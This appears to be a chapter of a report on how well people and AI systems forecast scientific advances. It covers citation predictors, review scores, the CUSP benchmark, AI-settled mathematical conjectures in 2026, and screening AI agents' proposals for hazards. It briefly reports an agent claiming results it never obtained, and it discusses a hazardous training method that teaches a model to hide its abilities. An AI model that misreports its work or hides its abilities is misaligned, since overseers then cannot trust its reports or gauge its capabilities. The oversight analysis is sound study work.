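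In a blinded test, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. The test included only successes, so it doesn't measure how often DELPHI raises false alarms. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* instead describes the result as judging correctly, in 19 of 20 cases, whether a paper would reach the top 5%. That would be much easier and no achievement, because someone who always answers "no" is also right 19 times in 20.

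The comparison with citations is more informative. DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of those that a citation threshold would have missed. Some of this advantage may come from the definition of impact, since the program uses a paper's early position in a network to predict its later position in the same network. Weis says that DELPHI extracts signals already in the data and isn't exactly predicting the future. It can rate a paper only after publication, so it can't be used to judge an experiment before it is run.

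Weis and Jacobson proposed using DELPHI to help choose what to fund, and other researchers objected. In Nature's *Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact* (2021), Daniel Koch of King's College London complained that a program that targets citations optimises "scientific self-reference", and Andreas Bender of Cambridge expected it to perpetuate existing biases. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo said she would never want such software to analyse her Hispanic-sounding female name for a funding decision. Weis replied that many funders already rely on citations and h-indices, and that he wanted to find deserving work they overlook. DELPHI's own inputs include authors' h-indices, which weakens his reply.

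Ludo Waltman of Leiden University pointed out that funding decisions based on a forecast can make it come true, a problem that better data can't fix. If funders put money into a field because a program rates it highly, more people will work in it and cite one another, and some high-impact papers will follow whether or not the money was well spent. He also noted that one influential study doesn't mean similar studies a few years later will be influential too. A funder could test for the first problem by supporting only a random half of the highly rated projects and comparing them with the other half, but the DELPHI forecasts for 2018 papers were not part of any such experiment.

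### Reviewers as forecasters

Funders and conferences mostly rely on experts instead. When reviewers score a paper or grant proposal, they are partly forecasting whether the work will be valuable. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how consistent these forecasts are by sending a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), a second committee would have accepted only about half of the papers that the first accepted, compared with a quarter if acceptance had been random.

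The organisers later checked whether the scores had predicted citations. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report no correlation among about 400 accepted papers (a coefficient of 0.05), but some correlation among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). The higher coefficient accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations, measured on a logarithmic scale.

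Scores should predict less well among accepted papers because their scores are all high. If scores are bell-shaped and a conference accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies one of about 0.15 among accepted papers, even if reviewers judge both groups equally well. With 400 papers, the margin of error is about ±0.10, so this effect and chance could explain most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05. Still, the scores were least useful for comparing papers that all scored well, which a conference has to do when choosing its best papers.

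Research on grants shows a similar pattern. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that projects with better scores from reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health produced more papers and citations. Ferric Fang and colleagues then looked only at projects with scores good enough to compete for funding, and found that the scores poorly predicted which projects would be more productive.

NeurIPS repeated its experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) concludes that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference were more selective, but not much more arbitrary if it accepted more papers. Reviewers can apparently identify weak papers more consistently than the best ones. An overseer who asks experts to screen agents' proposals could reasonably expect the same, and should use the scores to discard poor proposals before using them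 to choose the best.

### Predicting which ideas will meet

Citation forecasts start from a finished paper. Another line of work predicts what future papers will be about, on the theory that new ideas often combine old ones. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, did this for AI research in four steps:

1. A program extracted 64,719 recurring phrases, or concepts, from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers.
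2. It linked two concepts whenever the same title or abstract mentioned both, and dated the link.
3. A forecaster received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, with a list of 10 million unlinked pairs.
4. The forecaster ranked those pairs by how likely they were to have a link by 2021.

The best methods had an AUC of up to 0.93, which means they rated a random pair that became linked above a random pair that didn't up to 93% of the time. The AUC was above 0.995 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

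Many of the links behind these high scores are easy to predict. The ten most connected concepts include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". Almost any new concept in AI will soon appear in an abstract with one of these, so a forecaster can do well by favouring common phrases. This may also explain why links that form repeatedly are so predictable, though Krenn and colleagues do not determine the cause.

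*Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks* (2019) makes predictions from an earlier network of quantum physics concepts. Its top prediction, with a score of 1, joins "hybrid system" and "classical communication". Among rarer concepts with little in common, the highest score is 0.22, for "self pulsing" and "laser printing", followed by "photosynthesis" and "laser printing". A scientist might find these rarer pairs more interesting, but the model gives them much lower scores.

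### What the easy links contribute

Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* to measure how much easy cases matter. They used a language model to extract concepts from 221,000 abstracts, which let it recognise an idea even when the wording varied. They combined forecasts based on the shape of the network with forecasts based on the meanings of the concepts. The test covered 2 million unlinked pairs of concepts, of which 307 became linked between 2020 and 2022. The combined model had an AUC of 0.943.

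Of those 307 new links, 290 (94%) joined concepts that already shared a neighbour, compared with only 43% of all pairs in the test. Ranking pairs solely by whether they shared a neighbour would therefore have given an AUC of about 0.76, more than halfway from guessing to the best model's score.

The model identified 248 of the 290 near links but only 5 of the 17 distant ones, which are more likely to be surprising. A version that used only the network found 1 of the 17, so using the meanings of the words probably helps, but 17 cases are too few to be sure how much.

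A model can also have a high AUC when most of the links it predicts don't form. The combined model marked 165,467 pairs as likely to become linked, and 253 of them did. That is about one in 650, compared with one in 6,500 for pairs picked at random. Marwitz and colleagues accept this low hit rate because they want to give scientists ideas to consider, and an unused combination may still be a good one. But the list would be of little use to anyone who wanted to know what researchers would do next.

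*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) reports that models can also predict which pairs of concepts will become highly cited, with an AUC of 0.948 using 141 features of the network.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues made more specific predictions in 2019. They trained a simple language model on materials science abstracts and ranked materials by how closely their names were associated with "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Materials near the top were more likely than others to appear in later studies of thermoelectrics. A laboratory can act on a named material more easily than on a pair of phrases. But this test too counts a prediction as correct when scientists study the material, even if it performs badly.

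### Predicting the next AI paper

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh et al., 2026) tested how well current methods, including language models and agents, forecast AI research. It used 98,000 papers from October 2023 to September 2025, and the methods could use only information available before each paper appeared.

An agent given 12 hours to design and test its own forecasting methods made the best forecasts of how many citations AI papers would get in their first year. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the true counts. Their average error was 4.3 citations, which is large when the average paper gets fewer than six. Forecasts based only on a paper's title and abstract had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.37 for those based on the records of its authors and references, so early attention to a paper depends on more than who wrote it.

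Trends were hard to predict even for whole topics. Ajith and colleagues forecast how each of 202 topics' share of all papers would change over a year, and their best method had an R² of 0.17. For pairs of topics, extending each past trend in a straight line did best, with an R² of 0.19. They tried only simple methods here, so a better one may exist.

They also asked language models to write the title and abstract of a future paper. The models were told which earlier papers it would build on, which reveals much of the idea. Another model rated, from 1 to 10, how close each attempt was to the real abstract. An agent running GPT-5 averaged 5.9. The abstract of one of the earlier papers, picked at random, would have scored 4.3, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10.

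A few attempts came much closer. In one, the agent was given six papers about unanswerable questions and how language models represent truth. It proposed finding a direction in a model's internal activity that signals when the model lacks the information to answer. The real paper did that, and the attempt scored 9. However, the agent also described results it hadn't obtained, such as fewer false answers. It had no way to know whether the method would work, and published papers mostly report methods that did.

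Ajith and colleagues then had their models generate a year of imaginary AI papers, which could build on earlier imaginary ones. The papers became more and more alike, and were less varied than the real papers from the same year. So even if such a system often predicts the ordinary next step correctly, its predictions will probably miss much of what researchers try.

### Four questions about 4,760 advances

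*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, the broadest test of whether AI models can foresee advances. CUSP is based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. A language model turned these into 17,429 questions of four types, and a second model removed faulty ones.

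One of the results concerns painkillers. Researchers found that drugs which make an opioid receptor release a molecule called GTP, more than bind it, could strengthen morphine and fentanyl in mice without making fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart worse. The four types of question for this result were:

- whether anyone would show this by December 2025 (GPT-5.4 said no, which was wrong)
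- which of four approaches would solve the problem (it chose a different one)
- how the model itself would solve the problem
- when the result would appear (it said November 2029, almost four years late)

This table gives the results for events after each model's training cutoff. Another model graded the proposed solutions from 0 to 10.

| Model | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Own solution | Average date error |
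|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | | |

GPT-5.4 was very good at picking the right approach from four options. Across all events, its average confidence was 85%, close to its accuracy of 82%. But recognising the right approach is much easier than thinking of it. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own solution, it averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real method. These grades are rough, since the overall grades correlated at only 0.34 with human ones.

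### Why the yes-or-no score is so low

GPT-5.4 scored 49%, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". The test contains 2,755 real claims, for which the correct answer is yes, and 3,656 claims that a language model had altered, for which the correct answer is no. GPT-5.4 said yes to 64% of the real claims and 60% of the altered ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Always answering "no" doesn't separate them at all, and it scores higher only because the test contains more altered claims than real ones.

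The altered claims are a poor substitute for advances that failed to happen. In one question, forecasters must say whether researchers would show that contact between metal atoms matters more than the supporting oxide for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The original paper made the claim without the size limit, so the correct answer is "no". But its summary does not show that the claim is false for small particles, so a forecaster who understood the chemistry perfectly could still get the question wrong.

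Even with unrestricted web access, GPT-5.4 answered only 60% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 96% of the questions about approaches. It often found the right paper but overlooked the altered detail. The older GPT-4o scored 78% with web access, so at least some of the questions can be answered. But a test on which a model scores 60% even when it can look up the published papers is a poor measure of that model's foresight.

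The share of true claims in the test is also unnaturally high. A claim this specific rarely comes true by any given month, a point that appears in GPT-5.4's "no" answer on the painkiller result. But 43% of the test's claims are true, because the people who wrote them started from things that had happened. A well-calibrated forecaster who didn't know this would answer no to nearly every claim and score about 57%.

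People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison. Given the same background documents on 100 AI results, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They also scored higher on choosing approaches, with 67% to GPT-4o's 40%. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the results were already public and Wu and colleagues could only ask people to skip any they recognised. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare people with GPT-5.4, which is much better than GPT-4o at choosing approaches.

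Wu and colleagues conclude that access to more of the earlier literature helps but isn't enough. However, their figures suggest that it hardly helps with new events. When GPT-5.4 could search older documents, its accuracy on results after its training cutoff fell from 82% to 77% for approaches and from 53% to 49% for yes-or-no questions. With only 123 such events, both drops could be chance. The clear gains came on results from before the cutoff, where the search could find the answer itself.

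### Do models expect advances too late?

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, and Wu and colleagues warn that this could delay investment in fast-moving fields. But the questions that ask for a date only cover events that had already happened by March 2026, and that alone would make even a good forecaster's predictions look too late.

Suppose many advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the 48 months from January 2024. A forecaster who knows only this predicts the middle of the period, month 24, for all of them, and is right on average. If testers look only at the advances that arrived in the first 27 months, the period CUSP covers, the average arrival is month 13.5, so the forecasts appear to be 10.5 months too late. The later advances that would balance this out are missing from the test because they haven't happened yet.

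The effect is stronger for a recent model. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so its new events all fall within the following seven months. If it dates all of them after its training data end, its guesses can be at most about six months early, but they can be late by any amount. An average error of 9.5 months is therefore weak evidence of a bias. GPT-4o's average error of three years is harder to explain this way, although a few very late guesses can raise an average a lot, and its median error was lower, at 26 months.

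Other date results have the same flaw. Each model scored far worse than a constant guess of the average date of the events in its test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 and the constant guess scored 0.86. But nobody could have made that guess in advance, because it requires knowing when the test would end. Llama 3.3, which was the worst at choosing approaches, had the best date score of the six models. It put many of its predictions around the middle of 2025, which happened to score well.

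A fairer test would also include advances that hadn't happened by the end date, and count predictions of a later date as correct so far. CUSP has a set of questions about the future that could eventually provide such a test. In one, the models predicted when an AI system would score 83% on a test of using a computer. A system did so in May 2026, earlier than any of them predicted. That is only one case, and the questions that resolve first are again the ones where progress was fast. The models may be too cautious about AI, but CUSP can't yet show that they are.

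### Attention, importance and results

Citations and new links between concepts measure what other scientists did with an idea. They are a reasonable rough guide to importance when thousands of independent groups decide what to work on, but they are much less useful when one laboratory runs most of the research. That laboratory's agents may never publish. If they choose their topics with a forecasting program, Waltman's objection applies fully, because thousands of agents could cite one another's reports without finding anything of value.

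A forecast can also get a paper's topic right without predicting its finding. Suppose a network of concepts gives a high chance that some paper will soon discuss both the order of training texts and models that can tell when someone is testing them. The paper would link these two concepts whether it reported that training on easier texts first gives models this ability or that it doesn't.

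## What people expected before AI systems made their discoveries

AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. People had written down many of these problems years earlier, often with the answer they expected, so we can compare the results with those expectations. An expectation about an open problem can include forecasts of whether anyone will settle it, which answer is right, and when the answer will arrive, and each forecast needs its own score.

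### Competition mathematics

The earliest of these forecasts were about AI's mathematical ability, not particular theorems. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the record was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for the end of June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, nearly the level forecast for 2025.

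Steinhardt had found the forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. The contest's website limited how wide a range people could give, which may explain part of the error. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, made a separate forecast without that limit. 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its range for 2026.

The record-breaking result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have been too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, the accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date depends heavily on whether the next jump comes before or after that date.

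Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the record for June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast from a year earlier. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The paid forecasters did badly again on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

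In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them subject experts and some superforecasters with strong records on other questions. This table shows the probability that each group gave to what then happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
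|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is weaker evidence for expertise than it looks, because anyone who expected faster AI progress would have done better on all four questions. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend.

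### The Millennium problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. That autumn, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reported forecasts for the other six from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 277 experts. The panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

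The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

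*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) records that OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes on 8 September 2026. Hassabis had picked the right problem and was off by only about two months, though a rival company announced a solution first. He also knew about unpublished work that most of the panel could not see. But one success doesn't show that company heads are reliable forecasters, because they make many optimistic statements and people tend to remember the ones that come true.

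Forecasters who gave a low probability for 2027 will probably still score well despite the September proof. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", his squared error will be 0.0004, while someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule and said 90% would get 0.81.

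A similar problem affects Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the forecasters' median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. The question also had only 17 forecasters.

Specialists who made less formal predictions also underestimated AI. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author at first thought recent results had plainly refuted the prediction, but found the case more ambiguous after checking.

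### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the answer surprised nobody, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

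The date surprised nearly everyone. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the median forecast on Metaculus was 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 the month before. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Some of these forecasts were worse than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many people on Metaculus don't update their forecasts regularly, so its median was probably later than active forecasters believed. A median of 2035 also leaves half the probability for earlier dates, and some of that must have been on 2026. The superforecasters gave only a 10% probability to something that happened within two months, but one such miss doesn't show poor calibration.

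Claude did worse in a forecast Mowshowitz describes, giving a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who believed the 2035 median and thought the proof equally likely to arrive in any given week until it did would put the chance at about ln 2 / 9, or 7.7%, per year, which gives 0.8% for 40 days. Claude's question seems to have concerned one particular effort, which would justify a lower number, but hardly one sixteen times lower. Claude also failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

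Most outside forecasters lacked the most useful evidence. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the last stretch took 41 days. Anyone forecasting in July couldn't have known about the OpenAI result, and only a few people at Anthropic could have followed the work after it. In August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. In hindsight, that progress was more important than the failure, although the report looked like a reason for caution at the time.

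According to the argument from chess, people should be able to predict whether a strong player will reach its goal without predicting its moves. But they need to know how strong the player is, and by autumn 2026 the public record of what AI could prove was going out of date within weeks.

### Conjectures that turned out to be true

Few mathematicians attach a probability to a conjecture, but a published conjecture shows which answer its author expected and when. Several results from 2026 confirmed such expectations.

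The determinant and the permanent are two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are nearly identical, except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast way exists for the permanent. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on 23 November, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

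Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound. For a table with n rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. A "fast" method is one whose cost stays below a fixed power of n, but here the power itself keeps growing with n. The best known method still takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is vastly more than the bound. The proofs therefore settled the yes-or-no question that people had forecast, but not how hard the permanent is to compute.

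The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described its proof in an October 2026 announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had shown in 2025 that the Kakeya conjecture holds in three dimensions, as expected, which was already some evidence for the remaining cases. There seems to be no poll of specialists on local smoothing and no dated forecast for a proof.

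In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated a conjecture that rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups on random inputs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that most people in the field hadn't believed in such speed-ups even before the proof.

### Working assumptions that turned out to be false

Computer scientists also assume that certain problems have no fast solution, and they use these assumptions to show that many other problems are hard too. Several of these assumptions were disproved in October.

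The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can bring the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis is that no method can bring the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. In *Monochromatic Triangles, Triangle Listing and APSP*, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2020) call the shortest paths hypothesis one of the main hypotheses of their field. It mattered because Vassilevska Williams and Williams showed in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that this problem and several others on networks either all have substantially faster methods or none do.

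Virginia Vassilevska Williams then helped refute it. In October 2026, she and Alman published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The paper lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, so a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for it to run twice as fast. The prediction that no faster method exists was therefore wrong, though a prediction that no faster method would help in practice may still be right.

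The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the basic logic problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

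Dated opinions on this kind of assumption are rare, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gave one in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He wrote that researchers couldn't be completely confident in several such assumptions, but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. He named the unique games conjecture, which says that many problems are hard even to solve approximately, and a stronger version of the exponential-time hypothesis. Both remained open for another ten years, until OpenAI's models proved the first and refuted the second. Fortnow's forecast was vague, but his doubts were reasonable and he seems to have been right about the timing.

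His caution also shows why a "main hypothesis" is a poor substitute for a probability. Researchers may build on an assumption because it explains a lot, without being nearly certain that it is true. Much of the support for these assumptions was that clever people had looked for faster methods and failed. Suppose the chance that a faster method exists was p before anyone searched, and that people would have found an existing one with probability h. After they fail, the chance that it exists is

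p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a better method exists, and a 90% chance that people would have found it by now if it did. Their failure to find it lowers the chance that it exists to 9%. If the method is so complicated that people would have had only a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that it exists is still 41%. A saving of n^0.0008 is easy to miss, so decades of failure were weaker evidence against a better method than they seemed.

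With matrix multiplication, people made the opposite mistake and expected a faster method than is possible. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had been lowering the best known value of ω since the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson says he had always been sceptical, though he wrote this after the proof and had no strong argument for a higher value.

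### Questions where opinion is harder to establish

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that a fairly short path along the edges of a high-dimensional polyhedron connects any two of its corners. OpenAI's disproof came out on 24 November, and the researcher Sophie Huiberts described it in her post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The mathematician Francisco Santos had already disproved a stronger version in 2010. That might have made people doubt the weaker version too, but there doesn't seem to be a dated poll showing whether it did.

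The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. OpenAI disproved it in papers dated 4 December, according to GeekRadar's article *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Topologists had already proposed many possible counterexamples and then shown that a number of them were ordinary spheres. So people took a negative answer seriously, but we can't tell from this how likely they thought it was. For both questions, any claim about whether experts were surprised would rest mostly on memory.

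### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

One of the discoveries answered a historical question. In 2000, the US government adopted a standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. The standard contained "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret backdoor. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for anyone who could find out where the seeds came from.

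An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda reproduced the result and declared the bounty claimed.

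His bounty suggests that he thought somebody might settle the question, but there is no recorded forecast of when. People had a more specific idea of the answer than in the mathematical cases, and it was wrong. A recollection from inside the agency was a reasonable lead, but it made searchers concentrate on one kind of answer. A forecaster who had listed the possible sources and given some probability to a dull one would have done better.

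### The cases compared

In this table, "none" means that there seems to be no dated forecast.

| Question | Expected answer | Evidence of that belief | Forecast of timing | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | true | assumed for decades | 2035 (Metaculus), 2050 (Tao) | true |
| VP ≠ VNP | true | conjecture, late 1970s | none | true |
| Local smoothing | true | conjecture, 1991 | none | true |
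| Aaronson–Ambainis | true | conjecture, 2009 | none | true |
| Unique games | uncertain | Fortnow, 2016 | not soon | true |
| 3SUM | no faster method | use as an assumption | none | false |
| All-pairs shortest paths | no faster method | "main hypothesis", 2020 | none | false |
| Exponential time | no much faster method | proposed 1999, doubts in 2016 | not soon | false |
| Matrix multiplication | ω = 2 | later recollection | none | ω = 9/4 |
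| Polynomial Hirsch | unclear | none | none | false |
| Smooth 4-D Poincaré | unclear | none | none | false |
| Origin of the seeds | a joke phrase | an employee's memory | none | clock-started generator |

Eight of the mathematical questions had a reasonably clear expected answer, and four of those answers were right. These cases are far from a random sample, so one half isn't a reliable estimate of how often experts are right about open problems.

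### Problems that AI didn't solve

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had solved under 10% of the problems they were given, so they must have tried more than 3,700. A forecaster who gave each of those problems a 10% chance would have been close to calibrated, but someone who looked only at the 372 successes would think the forecaster had underestimated AI every time. The famous results of 2026 make the forecasts about them look worse than they were in the same way, though this can't explain why so many forecasts of AI's general ability were too low.

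The sample may also make experts look worse at predicting answers than they are. Finding one fast method is enough to refute the claim that a problem has no fast solution. Proving the claim requires ruling out every possible method, which is usually much harder. Suppose experts believe ten such claims and eight are true. If AI refutes the two false ones and can't yet prove any of the others, experts will have been wrong about every settled claim, even though they were right about eight of the ten. The results on VP ≠ VNP and the value of ω show that AI can now prove some claims of the harder kind, so this bias may shrink.

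All the mathematical problems in the table had also been listed as open problems before AI systems worked on them. Someone could have asked a forecaster about any of these problems, but not about the methods that the proofs introduced. For example, the proof of the unique games conjecture uses a new and bizarre recursive code, according to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years and had expected a more natural construction to work.

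Mathematicians also have an unusually good way to settle arguments about results, because software such as Lean can check proofs. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that nobody seemed to understand more than a few of the proofs yet, but Lean had already checked some of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Experiments on AI systems can rarely be checked this way. If an agent reports that a training method makes a model more honest, another team can repeat the run, but no program can check whether the test measured honesty.

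### P versus NP

The best-known remaining problem is whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

The prices also seemed inconsistent with each other. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within the next 37 days. If every later 37-day period had the same chance, the total by the start of 2028 would be about 85%. Traders may have been betting on a rumour that a proof already existed, which would make an answer more likely in the next few weeks than in later ones, but otherwise at least one of the prices was wrong.

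In 2022, Fortnow thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own. On 3 December, after the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, he told new readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect a solution to P versus NP soon.

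## What forecasts can and cannot do for oversight

Forecasts can help an overseer who has no idea what the agents will discover. Even rough ones might help the overseer screen proposed experiments for danger and decide which results people should check first or more closely. How well this works depends on how rare the outcome is and who makes the forecast.

### Screening proposals for danger

Suppose agents propose 10,000 experiments, and 10 of them would give a hazardous result, such as a training method that teaches a model to hide its abilities. Before any experiment runs, a forecaster reads every proposal and flags 80% of the hazardous ones, along with 5% of the harmless ones by mistake.

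| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

If one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, and screening flags 80% of hazardous proposals and 5% of harmless ones, only about one flagged proposal in 63 is hazardous. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are about a thousand times as many harmless proposals as hazardous ones.

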